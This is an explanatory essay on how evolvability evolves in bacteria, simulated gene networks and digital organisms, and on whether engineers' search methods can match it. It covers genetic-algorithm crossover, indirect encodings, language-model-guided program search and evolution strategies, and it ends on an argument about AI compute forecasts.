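The simulated networks that evolved to learn quickly used that ability within their own lifetimes, so selection could favour it directly. Evolvability, however, mostly benefits later generations. Selection depends on reproduction now, so a gene gets no advantage today from helping a species adapt in 1,000 generations. If the gene reduces reproduction by 1% and half of the population has it today, only about one individual in 23,000 will carry it by then.

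It is also hard for selection to favour a gene that increases evolvability without reducing its carriers' fitness. Wagner points out that evolvability is a tendency to produce useful mutations, and that organisms often acquire fewer than one mutation each time they copy their genome. Most carriers of the gene therefore reproduce exactly as they would have without it. Selection can favour the gene only through later mutations whose number or effects the gene changes. Biologists call this second-order selection, and it works only under restrictive conditions.

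Evolvability can still increase in several ways. A gene that raises the mutation rate may spread along with a beneficial mutation it caused. A lineage that adapts well may replace others that adapt poorly. A mutation that spreads because it helps immediately may also happen to make later adaptation easier.

### Mutators

A mutator is a gene variant that raises the mutation rate, usually by damaging the cell's system for repairing DNA. Suppose one bacterium in 10,000 carries a mutator that raises the rate 100-fold. These cells produce about 1% of the population's new beneficial mutations, so when a beneficial mutation takes over, there is about a 1% chance that it arose in a mutator cell. If it did, and the bacteria are asexual, the mutator takes over with it, which biologists call hitchhiking.

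Sex largely prevents a mutator from spreading alongside the beneficial mutations it causes. If the mutator and the beneficial mutation are on different chromosomes, they have an even chance of separating in each generation. A mutation with a 2% advantage takes hundreds of generations to spread, but the mutator shares that advantage for only the first few. A mutator also needs an environment where many improvements are still available. Once the population is well adapted, nearly all the extra mutations are harmful, and selection starts to remove the mutator.

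The biologist Richard Lenski started 12 asexual populations of *E. coli* from a single strain in 1988, and they have since evolved for more than 73,000 generations with little food. Maddamsetti and Grant (2020), in *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, report that six of the populations became mutators, meaning that their mutation rates rose. The first mutator genes appeared at about generation 1,250 in one population and about generation 34,750 in another. Maddamsetti and Grant think these genes probably spread by hitchhiking with highly beneficial mutations.

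The rate of new point mutations later fell clearly in three of the six populations. In one of these, an extra copy of a six-letter sequence in a DNA repair gene had raised the mutation rate. Cells that had returned to the normal three copies took over by about generation 42,250, which brought the rate back to near its original level.

*Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports that mutators had a mutation rate about 100 times higher, but that beneficial mutations accumulated to a similar extent in the mutator and ordinary populations. This is roughly what we would expect from clonal interference. Mutators are good evidence that second-order selection exists, but they only increase the number of mutations, not the proportion that are useful.

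### Lineages with better prospects

Two lineages can have the same mutation rate and still differ in how much later mutations help them. Woods, Barrick and colleagues found an example in one of Lenski's populations (*Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, 2011). They revived four bacteria frozen at generation 500, two from a lineage that later took over the population and two from competitors that died out. At generation 500, the eventual winners were about 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. If the gap had stayed the same, the winners would have gone extinct within about 350 generations.

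To find out whether the winners were lucky, the researchers restarted evolution ten times from each of the four bacteria and let it run for 883 generations. The first beneficial mutations to spread raised the eventual winners' fitness by only about 1.8% more than the eventual losers', leaving the winners about 4.5% behind. By the end, the winners' descendants were about 2.1% fitter on average than the losers', though some of the losers' descendants were fitter than some of the winners'.

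The difference came partly from *topA*, a gene that affects how tightly DNA coils and so influences the activity of many other genes. Both lineages had a beneficial mutation in *topA*, but the two mutations changed neighbouring amino acids in its protein. In the restarted populations, 6 of the 20 bacteria tested from the winning lineage had mutations in another regulatory gene, *spoT*, compared with none of the 20 from the losing lineage. When the researchers put one of these mutations into both original lineages, it had a large benefit in the eventual winners but no significant benefit in the eventual losers. Mutation rates don't seem to explain the result, because four sequenced descendants of the winners had a total of 16 new mutations, compared with 15 in four descendants of the losers.

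The *spoT* mutation was about as beneficial in the original ancestor as in the winners. The winning lineage had therefore kept the ability to benefit from this mutation, which the losers' *topA* mutation had removed, but it had not become better at evolving than its ancestor in this respect. Competition between lineages preserved evolvability here, which is easier than increasing it.

Competition between lineages can favour evolvability only if the population is large enough for several lineages to gain beneficial mutations before any one of them takes over. The resulting competition, called clonal interference, slows adaptation but gives the more evolvable lineages time to catch up. In a sexual species, recombination keeps mixing lineages, so the nearest equivalent is competition between species. Species split and die out far less often than bacterial lineages replace one another, so selection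 between them has fewer chances to build anything complicated.

### A genetic switch built by selection among lineages

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) made competition between lineages much stronger. They grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in unshaken tubes of broth. Cells that produce a lot of cellulose form a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Mutants that produce no cellulose then do well in the mat. But when these mutants start a fresh tube, they use up the oxygen in the liquid, which gives new cellulose-producing mutants an advantage at the surface.

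Each lineage had to evolve back and forth between these two types. It had six days to produce mutants without cellulose and then three days to produce mutants with it. The researchers started each new tube from a single colony of the required type, so every change needed a new mutation. If a lineage failed, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen lineage that had succeeded. They ran four groups of eight lineages.

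One group died out at the 48th change. In two others, mutators took over, with mutation rates 300 and 350 times normal. In the fourth, the overall mutation rate didn't change, but a short stretch of one gene became extremely mutable.

The gene normally helps to keep cellulose production off. It contains the seven-letter sequence GGTGCCC near its start, and the cell sometimes slips when copying this sequence and adds a second copy. Because cells read genes three letters at a time, the seven extra letters disrupt the reading of everything after them. The gene then stops working, and the cell starts to make cellulose. Losing the extra copy repairs the gene, and so does gaining two more, because three extra copies add 21 letters, which is a multiple of three.

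Slips become more common as the number of copies grows. With five extra copies, the gene mutated this way more than 10,000 times as often as it did in the ancestor. In the fourth group, the share of lineages that died out at each change fell from 26% to 10% after the number of copies began to vary.

Selection among cells favoured the mutations that led to the switch because they had immediate benefits, so no foresight was needed. The successful lineage had already gained 24 mutations in or near this gene, each of which produced the cell type required at the time. Some damaged the gene, and others compensated by making the cell transcribe it (copy it into RNA) more often. Transcription eventually rose 30-fold, which probably made slips more likely. Selection among lineages favoured the particular series of mutations that made later changes reliable.

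Barnett and colleagues then started 32 new lineages from a cell with one extra copy of the sequence. The populations were 30 times smaller and had only 24 hours for each change. Every lineage that made the first change by losing its extra copy died out at the next one. Lineages that gained copies survived, and after ten changes they had eight extra copies on average. So the switch could quickly evolve to suit a faster schedule.

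It also seemed to help with adaptations unrelated to cellulose. Of the cells that stopped making cellulose through a change in the number of copies, 21% also had another new mutation, compared with 6% of those that stopped for other reasons. A lineage that switches early has more time for other improvements to spread. Some of the additional mutations proved beneficial in tests, including two that together made the cellulose-producing type about 40% fitter.

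The Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025) quotes Paul Rainey, the senior researcher, as saying that evolution can gain what appears to be "foresight", though the switch is more like memory because it returns the bacteria to states that were useful before. Barnett and colleagues describe their selection regime as contrived and expect such strict conditions to be rare in nature. Their best natural example is bacteria that infect animals and repeatedly face similar immune defences. These bacteria have many such switches, and a combination of them might help even against a new defence. It's much less clear that lineage selection could be this strong for animals.

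### Mutations that help now and later

A mutation that increases evolvability can spread more easily if it also helps its carriers immediately. Wagner describes a 2020 experiment by his group on a protein that glows yellow. For four rounds, the researchers mutated the protein and selected for yellow light. In some populations they kept only the brightest 20% of the yellow cells, and in others they kept every cell that glowed yellow at all. They then selected all the populations for green light over four more rounds, keeping only the top 0.01% each time.

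The populations that had been under strong selection for yellow evolved green light faster, and their green light was brighter. Five mutations had become common in these populations, and several of them helped the protein fold correctly. Better folding made the yellow light brighter and the protein more robust, so it could tolerate other mutations, including ones that turned it green. Wagner attributes more than 75% of each mutation's benefit for adaptation to this robustness, and concludes that the greater evolvability was not just a by-product of selection for brightness.

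That conclusion is only partly convincing. The robustness could have helped these mutations spread in the first four rounds by protecting the yellow protein from harmful mutations. But nobody was selecting for green light then, so the benefit for green was a by-product. The experiment does show that selection for performing one function well can make a related function easier to evolve.

Something similar happened in proteins that respond to steroid hormones by attaching to DNA. Wagner describes how researchers reconstructed an ancestor of these proteins from more than 450 million years ago. As some of its descendants evolved to attach to a different DNA sequence, 11 mutations outside the part that recognises the sequence made the protein attach to DNA more robustly. These mutations increased by more than 20-fold the share of mutants that could use the new sequence. We don't know how much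 they helped when they first appeared.

Gene duplication can also help both immediately and later. If an enzyme weakly performs a useful second reaction, extra copies of its gene increase that reaction by producing more of the enzyme. They also give mutation more chances to improve the reaction. But duplication doesn't always speed up adaptation. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which *E. coli* with one or two copies of a gene for a glowing protein evolved towards a new colour. Populations with two copies accumulated more variation but didn't consistently reach the new colour faster, often because one copy stopped working before it became useful.

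Sex and the genetic code may fit this pattern too, since protection from parasites and from translation errors are immediate benefits.

### Lynch's alternative

In a 2007 paper on the frailty of adaptive explanations for complexity, the geneticist Michael Lynch questioned whether we need selection to explain evolvability. Pigliucci (2008), in *The Proper Role of Population Genetics in Modern Evolutionary Theory*, summarises Lynch's argument and replies to it point by point. Lynch sees evolution as the result of selection, mutation, recombination and genetic drift. Drift is random change in how common a gene is, and it has more influence in small populations. Lynch argues that mutation, duplication and drift can make genomes complex and modular, and that nobody has shown that selection directly favoured modularity or evolvability.

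The argument applies well to regulatory DNA. Each added regulatory sequence is a place where a mutation can do damage. If a sequence has ten important letters and each mutates about once in 100 million copies, the added risk is about one in ten million per generation. In a population of 10,000, a difference that small matters far less than chance, so selection can't remove the sequence. Selection can remove smaller burdens in bacteria because their populations are much larger. Animals may therefore have accumulated some of their regulatory DNA because selection was too weak to prevent it.

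Drift can also make a genome more modular without selection for modularity, for example when the two copies of a duplicated gene each lose a different enhancer. Lynch suggests that differences in evolvability between groups of organisms are by-products of the larger genomes and longer generations that came with multicellular life.

Pigliucci accepts that drift probably explains much of the extra DNA in complex organisms, but argues that Lynch is too quick to apply conclusions about genomes to bodies. Drift can make a genome more complicated, but it doesn't explain why the parts of a body work so well together. If gene networks affect those parts, selection must have influenced the networks to some extent. Pigliucci also rejects Lynch's rule that biologists should accept an adaptive explanation only after showing that simpler, nonadaptive ones fail. He would compare all the explanations by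 how well they fit the evidence.

Lynch's caution is still useful, because an apparent trend towards greater evolvability can be misleading. *Evolvability Is Inevitable* describes a model where each organism inherits a level of evolvability and a position on a grid that represents its way of life. No organism has an advantage over another, but the more evolvable lineages move further from the starting point, so they are more common in the outlying positions. Someone who looked at how many ways of life had evolved might conclude that evolvability had generally increased, even if the average organism was no more evolvable than before.

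The later experiments are better evidence against Lynch's argument in bacteria than in animals. The *Pseudomonas* switch shows that selection can build a mechanism for faster adaptation, at least when lineages compete directly, but nobody has done a comparable experiment on enhancers or body plans. Lynch has continued to dispute the idea that selection inevitably produces complexity, according to the Why Evolution Is True blog post *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (2025). Pigliucci's strongest point may be that evolvability affects later evolution however it arose. For example, an enhancer that spread by drift still lets one organ change without disturbing another.

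### Evolution as a form of learning

Richard Watson, Loizos Kounios and their colleagues argue that selection in past environments could prepare organisms for new ones if the old and new environments share some structure. They draw on machine learning, where a program trained on photographs of cats can recognise a cat it has never seen because the new photograph shares features with the old ones. *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (Kounios, Clune and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea with a simulated gene regulatory network, a set of genes that raise or lower each other's activity.

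In the main simulation, 100 genes controlled 100 traits, shown as a 10-by-10 grid of black or white squares. At first, each gene controlled one trait directly. Evolution could then add connections that let the traits influence one another during development. Fitness depended on whether neighbouring squares matched or differed as they did in a target picture of concentric squares. Of the 2^100 possible pictures, only the target and its negative satisfied all these conditions.

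The problem is hard because one area of the picture can match the target while the area next to it matches the negative. Each area is correct on its own, but they conflict where they meet. Fixing this requires changing many squares, and changing just one usually makes the picture worse. A population that changes one gene at a time therefore gets stuck on a local peak.

The simulation repeated this search 1,600 times, for 5,000 generations each. Before each search, it reset the genes to new random values but kept the connections that had evolved so far. The searches therefore ended on many different local peaks, while the connections slowly changed in response to all of them.

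Suppose two neighbouring squares ought to match. On some peaks both are black, and on others both are white. If each gene controls one square, the average colour of each square is uninformative because black and white cancel out. But a connection between the squares can record that they match, as they do on most peaks. Connections that fit most peaks grow stronger, while those that fit only a few tend to cancel out.

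A mutation that strengthens the right connection spreads because it improves the current organism, so this process doesn't require selection for future benefits. The mutation also makes the same combination of traits more likely to appear later, including in organisms that differ in other ways. Kounios and colleagues explain that this process is mathematically equivalent to a simple form of neural-network learning that strengthens connections between units that are active together.

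The researchers then tested the result from 1,000 random starting points. Evolution never found either of the two best pictures with the original direct map, but it found one of them every time with the evolved network. Randomly generated networks did much worse, so simply having a network did not explain the improvement.

The advantage remains even after counting the generations spent evolving the network. The 1,600 searches took eight million generations in total. In one comparison, 1,000 searches with the direct map ran for 40,000 generations each, or 40 million in total, and all ended with lower fitness than the searches with the evolved network. This count favours the network, however, because the simulation replaced about 10,000 small mutations to its connections with a single larger change between searches.

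The result also depends on several choices that made the problem easy to learn. Fitness depended on relationships between pairs of traits, which is the kind of relationship the network stored. The connections changed much more slowly than the genes, which kept the network from becoming too specialised for one peak. The simulation used a single typical genotype and accepted any mutation that improved it, whereas in a real population chance often eliminates good mutations.

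In a second version, with 40 traits, the researchers chose the conditions at random, so many of them conflicted. The evolved network again reached higher fitness on average, mostly because it found the direct map's best solutions more reliably. Unlike in the picture version, it did not find a clearly better class of solution.

Both versions also trained and tested the network on the same fitness landscape, so the rules for what counted as a good solution stayed the same even when the solutions were new. Producing new solutions is still a form of generalisation, and it goes further than the *Pseudomonas* switch, which only restored earlier states. But a network that has learned how neighbouring squares go together would have no obvious advantage if the environment began to require something unrelated.

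### Digital organisms and unfamiliar tasks

*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) compared adaptation to familiar and unfamiliar environments more directly. The experiments used Avida, a system in which self-copying programs called digital organisms compete for space. Each program had 100 instructions, and a population could contain up to 22,500 of them. Programs that performed certain logical tasks received more computing time, which let them reproduce faster.

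There were two environments, and tasks rewarded in one were penalised in the other. Some populations stayed in one environment, and others switched between them about every 3, 30 or 300 generations. Another set faced a random selection of rewards and penalties that changed about every 30 generations. Each condition had 20 populations, which evolved for about 30,000 generations.

The researchers then took the most common program from each population, produced every version of it with one or two mutations (more than three million per program), and counted how many were perfectly adapted to the opposite environment. The median was about 45,800 after regular switches every 30 generations, about 4,600 after switches every 300 generations, 16 in the random environments and 1 in one of the constant environments. Frequent, predictable change had moved the populations to genotypes from which a few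 mutations could easily produce a program that performed the other set of tasks.

In a second set of experiments, the mutation rate could evolve too. Populations that started with about one error per 1,000 copied instructions stayed close to that rate when the environment switched every 30 generations. In a constant environment, the rate fell more than 100-fold, which makes sense if most mutations there were harmful.

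Finally, the researchers gave the evolved programs an environment with 127 new tasks and another 30,000 generations to adapt. Programs that had evolved with a fixed mutation rate did about equally well whatever their history, so easy access to the two familiar sets of tasks didn't help with new ones.

The results were different for programs whose mutation rates had evolved. Descendants of the original program evolved the ability to perform a median of 30 new tasks, compared with about 42 for descendants of programs from the environment that switched every 30 generations and about 18 for those from the environment that switched every three. The same differences appeared when the researchers transferred the evolved mutation rates to programs from the fixed-rate experiments, but disappeared when they gave all the programs the original rate.

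In this experiment, past selection made familiar solutions easier to reach, but only a higher mutation rate helped with unfamiliar problems. That doesn't rule out more general forms of evolvability. Avida's programs have no tissues or organs, so they can't show whether facilitated variation in animals helps with new problems. The two environments also penalised generalist programs, and Kumawat and colleagues caution that the results may strictly apply only to large asexual populations with high mutation rates. In a sexual species, recombination would make a high mutation rate harder to maintain.

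## What happens when engineers build these features into search algorithms

Sex, regulatory switches and growth rules had to evolve, but an engineer can write a rough equivalent of some of them in a few lines of code. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) proposes starting artificial evolution with a population that can already reproduce, recombine and develop, so that no computation is needed to discover these abilities. If a feature is this easy to copy, it gives evolution no lasting advantage over engineers. But copying it helps only if it makes the search faster, and computer scientists have argued for decades about whether recombination does.

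### Crossover on the royal road

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, usually strings of bits, and breeds new candidates from the better ones. It uses both mutation and crossover, a simple form of recombination. One-point crossover copies the first part of a string from one parent and the rest from the other. Uniform crossover takes each bit from either parent at random. John Holland, who developed genetic algorithms, explained their success with the building-block hypothesis, which holds that the algorithms find short groups of bits that raise fitness and combine them into larger, fitter groups.

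Royal road functions were meant to be ideal for recombination. In the simplest one, a string has 64 bits in eight blocks of eight. A block earns eight points if all its bits are 1 and no points otherwise. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, report that a genetic algorithm had to score 61,334 strings on average before it found the best one. A simple hill climber needed 6,179. The climber kept a single string, flipped one random bit at a time and accepted any change that did not lower the score.

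Two other hill climbers, which accepted only improvements, never found the best string within 256,000 trials. From most strings, no single flip completes a block and raises the score, so they got stuck. *Fitness Landscapes*, by Mitchell and Forrest, explains that the successful climber could explore such plateaus because it also accepted flips that made no difference. These flips helped it in the same way that harmless mutations help a population spread along a neutral network.

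The hill climber takes about 301 flips to complete one block by itself. Once seven of the eight blocks are complete, only one flip in eight falls in the unfinished block, so the last block takes about eight times as long. The estimated total for all eight blocks is 301 × (8/8 + 8/7 + ... + 8/1), or about 6,550 flips, which is close to the measured average.

The genetic algorithm was slow partly because of hitchhiking, which also slows adaptation in living populations. When one string completed a block, it left many copies, and the zeros elsewhere in the string spread with the block. The population then lost much of the variety it needed to complete the other blocks.

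Mitchell and colleagues also analysed an idealised genetic algorithm without this problem. It draws random strings, saves each block the first time it appears, and immediately combines the saved blocks. A given block appears in one random string in 256, and finding all eight takes about 700 draws, roughly a ninth of the hill climber's total. However, this algorithm only works if its designer specifies in advance which blocks matter. It resembles Wilf and Ewens's guesser, who is told which letters are right.

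A later royal road suited the real genetic algorithm better. It had 128 bits in 16 blocks, and the score rose only when a string reached a new level by completing one block, then a neighbouring pair, then a group of four. The genetic algorithm took about as long as the hill climber to complete a block, but was much faster at reaching the next two levels. Neither completed the whole string within a million trials.

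Even when genetic algorithms succeed, they may not do so by combining building blocks. *A natural approach to studying schema processing* (2017) traced the building blocks in each generation and found that only about 25% to 35% came from combining blocks from the previous generation. Mutation had disrupted some combinations, and selection or a badly placed crossover had prevented others.

### Crossover with a random partner

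Crossover combines information from two individuals, but it also changes many bits at once, which might help by itself. In *Crossover, Macromutation, and Population-based Search*, Jones proposed separating these effects by replacing one parent with a random string. If the algorithm does just as well, crossover is only acting as a large mutation, and there may be no reason to keep a population. Jones's dissertation, *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search* (1995), calls this the "headless chicken" test.

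Suppose one string on the first royal road has its first four blocks complete and another has its last four. One of the 63 possible crossover points joins these halves into the best string. A random string would have the last four blocks complete only about once in four billion (2^32) tries. But if the second string had the same four blocks complete as the first, it would have no new complete blocks to contribute, so crossover needs a population that is both fit and varied.

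The test has produced mixed results. *Subtree Crossover* (1997) applied it to computer programs represented as trees, as in Koza's work, and found that random partners did as well as real ones or better. In *Evolving A-Type Artificial Neural Networks* (2011), real partners beat random ones on two tasks that involved evolving small networks. Crossover can evidently do more than a large mutation, but engineers have to check whether it does for their particular problem and representation.

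### Problems that crossover solves

Jansen and Wegener (1998), in *On the Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms*, proved that crossover can make a very large difference. They used a function called Jump, in which a string's fitness rises with its number of 1s until only a few zeros remain. Changing some of those zeros to 1s makes the string much worse, but changing all of them makes it the best possible, so a search has to change them all at once to avoid the low-fitness strings in between.

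With 100 bits and a jump of three, a string with 97 ones scores 100, one with 98 scores 2, one with 99 scores 1, and one with 100 scores 103. If mutation flips each bit with a probability of 1%, the chance that it flips only the three zeros in a string with 97 ones is 0.01³ × 0.99^97, or about one in 2.7 million.

Two parent strings with 97 ones each and zeros in different places differ at six positions. Uniform crossover picks the 1 at all six with probability 1/2^6, or one in 64. Mutation must then leave the result unchanged, which reduces the chance to about one in 175. This is still about 15,000 times the chance of success by mutation from a single parent.

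The calculation assumes that the zeros are in different places. If the whole population descends from one successful string, most pairs have zeros in the same places, and crossover can't remove them. Jansen and Wegener therefore had to prove that mutation spreads the zeros out. For a jump of fixed size *m* in a string of *n* bits, they showed that the expected number of trials is at least on the order of *n*^*m* with mutation alone and at most on the order of *n*² log *n* with crossover.

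Their proof required crossover to be very rare, because they couldn't rule out that frequent crossover would destroy the population's variety. Opris, Lengler and Sudholt (2024), in *Achieving Tight O(4^k) Runtime Bounds*, explain that later proofs for the standard algorithm with frequent crossover had shown a saving of only about a factor of *n*. They got much better results by changing the algorithm to make several children from each pair of parents and keep the best. This gives distant parents a better chance of producing an acceptable child, which helps preserve variety.

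Crossover gives an even larger advantage on other constructed problems. *A building-block royal road where crossover is provably essential*, published in 2007, describes a building-block function that a genetic algorithm can solve in polynomial time, while search by mutation alone takes exponentially long. *A Many-Objective Problem Where Crossover Is Provably Indispensable* proves that crossover exponentially speeds up a widely used algorithm for optimizing several objectives at once on one such problem. These proofs show that crossover can be essential, but not how often practical problems have the right structure.

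Crossover has a small proven benefit on the simplest additive problem, where every correct bit adds one point. *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* (Sudholt) shows that a broad class of genetic algorithms is at least twice as fast with crossover as the fastest algorithm that uses only standard mutation. Crossover helps when a mutation fixes one bit and damages another, which leaves the score unchanged. The population can keep this mutant, and crossover can later combine its good bit with the parent's.

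This result is compatible with MacKay's speed-up of about 4,000 for a genome of 10^8 bits, because MacKay counted generations and Sudholt counted trials. MacKay's sexual population, with 100,000 parents and 200,000 children per generation, would test about five billion individuals in 25,000 generations. A hill climber that flips one random bit at a time would need only about 1.8 billion trials.

Recombination still saves a lot of time, because the hill climber must run its 1.8 billion trials one after another. The hill climber also needs an exact measurement of each tiny improvement, which is never available in nature. Recombination may therefore be less useful to an engineer who can measure fitness exactly than to an animal population.

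Crossover can also make a population worse. Andrews and Salzberg (2004), in *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, modified MacKay's model so that bits come in pairs, and a pair is good if its two bits match. Suppose half of the pairs are 00 and half are 11, so every pair matches. Their equations treat each bit as an independent draw from the whole population, so after one round of this mixing only half of the pairs still match. If 90% of the pairs had been 00, 82% would still match. The damage shrinks as the population settles on one solution, but crossover then has less variety to combine.

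### Direct and indirect encodings

An encoding is an engineer's version of the genotype-phenotype map. In a direct encoding, each gene sets one feature of the design. In an indirect encoding, one gene can affect many features, usually through rules that build the design. A compact genome specifies a large brain in a similar way.

In a direct encoding of a six-legged robot, for example, each leg might have its own number that sets how far it swings, so lengthening every stride would take six matching mutations. An indirect encoding might instead calculate each leg's swing from its position on the body, so that a single mutation lengthens all six strides. But if one leg breaks and needs a different swing from the rest, the direct encoding may adapt with one mutation, while the indirect one may need a more complicated rule.

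In *Evolvability signatures of generative encodings*, Tarapore and Mouret (2015) compared five ways of encoding the walk of a simulated six-legged robot. The direct encoding had 23 numbers, which set the strength and timing of rhythmic movements. In the four indirect encodings, the genome described a small network that took positions on the body as input and output the controller's settings.

They evolved 20 populations with each encoding for 8,000 generations, then made 1,000 random mutants of the best robot from each. The table gives median results. A higher gait difference means mutants walked less like the original robot.

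| Encoding and controller | Distance walked in 5 seconds | Loss of performance after mutation | Gait difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, fixed rhythm | 1.92 m | 11.9% | 0.33 |
| Indirect, fixed rhythm | 1.79 m | 12.7% | 0.36 |
| Indirect, fixed rhythm with feedback | 1.68 m | 16.6% | 0.74 |
| Indirect, neural network | 2.93 m | 78.9% | 0.95 |
| Indirect, movements triggered by footfall | 2.78 m | 43.1% | 0.99 |

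The neural network produced very different gaits, but most of them were much worse. The last encoding also produced very different gaits, but with less loss of performance. Its controller started a new cycle of movement whenever a foot touched the ground, so the robot could adjust its rhythm as it walked.

Tarapore and Mouret then removed legs and let the robots evolve again. Robots with the last encoding needed 373 generations to regain 85% of their original performance after losing one leg, and 957 after losing both middle legs. The other four encodings took at least ten times as long in both cases. When the robots lost the middle leg on one side and the rear leg on the other, even the last encoding needed about 8,500 generations, and its advantage was no longer statistically clear.

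An indirect encoding doesn't guarantee faster adaptation. When the direct and indirect encodings used the same fixed rhythm, they gave nearly the same results. The successful combination also had a different controller and could use faster movements, so the experiment can't show how much of its advantage came from the encoding. Still, Tarapore and Mouret cite many earlier comparisons in which indirect encodings performed better or produced more beneficial mutations.

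An encoding can also improve during the search. In *Self-adaptive exploration in evolutionary search*, Toussaint used sets of rewriting rules as genotypes. Different rule sets could produce the same phenotype but respond differently to mutation. The simulated populations evolved towards short rule sets in which mutations tended to change traits together when the fitness function linked those traits.

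Engineers often supply such structure by hand. A convolutional neural network applies the same small filter at every position in an image. A filter with nine numbers can control 90,000 connections across 10,000 positions, so the network doesn't have to learn separately how to detect an edge in each place. This structure is easy to copy because engineers already know that an edge looks much the same wherever it appears, but they have no comparably simple rule for growing an intelligent brain.

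### Language models that propose changes

Most genetic algorithms mutate a program without any information about what its parts do. Since 2022, researchers have also used language models, which learn from large amounts of text and code, to propose the changes. Selection still works by running each new program and keeping those that score well.

In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman, Gordon and colleagues measured the value of this step separately from the rest of the search. They put up to five bugs into a short program and counted how often a single round of changes repaired it. The success rate of conventional mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, reaching zero at five. A language model trained on code edits did much better, and its success rate fell noticeably only at the fifth bug.

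We should expect this exponential decline if changes are random and independent. If each correct repair has a one-in-1,000 chance, five at once have a chance of one in 10^15. A language model can infer from the surrounding code what the program should do and make several related repairs together. It can therefore cross fitness valleys that would stop a search in which each single change must improve the program.

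AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applied this method to much larger programs. A user supplies a working program and an automatic test that scores it. The system selects earlier programs from a database and gives them to a language model with a request for an improved version. It runs and scores the new program, then adds it to the database if it is promising. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires.

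DeepMind's researchers tested the parts of AlphaEvolve by removing them one at a time (an ablation). Results got worse when they used only a smaller language model, left background information out of the requests, or made every proposal start from the original program. The last result shows that cumulative selection still helped, even with better proposals. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of proposals where FunSearch, DeepMind's system from 2023, had used millions. The two systems differed in many ways, so we can't credit the whole reduction to the better language model.

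*EvoOtter* (2026) extends the method to writing tests that reproduce software bugs. It uses a language model to combine candidate tests, which is a form of crossover. Removing crossover reduced one version's performance by more than 10% on both of its benchmarks. When none of the candidates correctly reproduced the bug, crossover produced a test that did so about 12% of the time with two methods of choosing candidates and 6% with a third. Some of this benefit might come from giving the model another attempt. Jones's test could help check this too, by replacing one of the candidates with an unrelated test.

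AlphaEvolve's database improves during the search, but its language models stay fixed. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026) also used the scores to update the model's parameters during the search, so that it became more likely to propose the kinds of change that had worked on the problem at hand. This is an engineered version of the learning from past selection that Kounios and colleagues simulated in a gene network.

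None of these results is a clean comparison with nature, because the language models learned from human writing. When a model suggests a standard programming technique, it draws on work people have already done, using brains that evolution produced. Engineers can legitimately use this knowledge to save computation, but the saving doesn't show that they could have found intelligence with so little computation if they had no examples of intelligent work.

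The proposals also take more computation than random mutations. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each word fragment performs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per fragment, so a proposal of 1,000 fragments takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, not counting training. Flipping a bit takes almost no computation. Better proposals are therefore most useful when testing a candidate takes a lot of resources or when random changes almost never work.

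### Gradient descent and evolution strategies

Engineers train most neural networks by gradient descent, which doesn't propose changes at random. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's error, then adjusts all the parameters to reduce that error. The calculation takes only about three times as much computation as running the network once, however many parameters there are.

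Evolution strategies estimate the same information by trial and error. They make many copies of a network, add different random noise to the parameters of each copy and score each copy. They then move the original parameters towards the noise that produced high scores. Because every copy contributes to the next network, this works somewhat like recombination among hundreds or thousands of parents.

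Trial and error takes more runs as the number of parameters, *n*, grows. As in Fisher's geometric model, most random directions are nearly at right angles to the best one when *n* is large, so estimating the best direction well takes on the order of *n* randomly altered copies. For a network with 100,000 parameters, that means roughly 100,000 runs instead of the equivalent of three. Fewer runs are often enough in practice, because a rough estimate can be good enough and many directions barely affect the score.

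In OpenAI's 2017 experiments, evolution strategies were as much as 1,000 times slower than gradient descent at training a network to recognise handwritten digits. On Atari video games, however, they did almost as well as a standard gradient-based method. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that, with about the same amount of computation, they did better on 23 games and worse on 28.

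In digit recognition, the correct answer is known, so gradient descent can trace the error back through the whole network. A game provides only a score, often long after the moves that earned it, so a gradient-based method must also estimate by trial and error which moves were good. This removes much of its advantage.

Evolution strategies have recently become practical for much larger networks. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used them to adjust pretrained language models with up to eight billion parameters. With only 30 noisy copies per update, the method outperformed two standard reinforcement-learning methods on an arithmetic puzzle. The calculation above would suggest billions of copies, so relatively few directions must have mattered for this task. The models had already learned most of what they needed through gradient descent.

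Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, reduced the computation needed to run the copies by giving the noise a simpler mathematical structure. For models with a billion parameters and large populations, this made training about 100 times as fast as with ordinary evolution strategies. Gradient descent still has the advantage of an exact gradient and remains the standard way to train large language models from scratch, but evolution strategies are a serious alternative when the only feedback is a final score.

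Natural selection also works with little feedback, since an animal's reproductive success doesn't identify which of its genes helped. An engineer who tried to evolve intelligence by scoring whole lifetimes would get just as little, so the thousandfold advantage on handwritten digits wouldn't apply. But engineers can choose a task that gives more feedback, such as predicting text. A language model gets a correct answer to learn from at every word fragment, and gradient descent can use each one to adjust billions of parameters.

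## Whether evolved evolvability calls for a smaller discount

Engineers can copy crossover in a few lines of code, and with gradient descent they can do something evolution never could. Forecasters still have to decide what follows from the finding that evolution was a better search than its reputation. The argument for a smaller discount goes roughly like this:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence with about 10^41 FLOP of neural computation.
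2. People who expect engineers to need far less usually expect it because they think evolution searched inefficiently.
3. Evolution searched more efficiently than they think, because life had sex, an error-tolerant genetic code, modular gene regulation and other evolved aids.
4. The more efficiently evolution searched, the less engineers can save by searching better.

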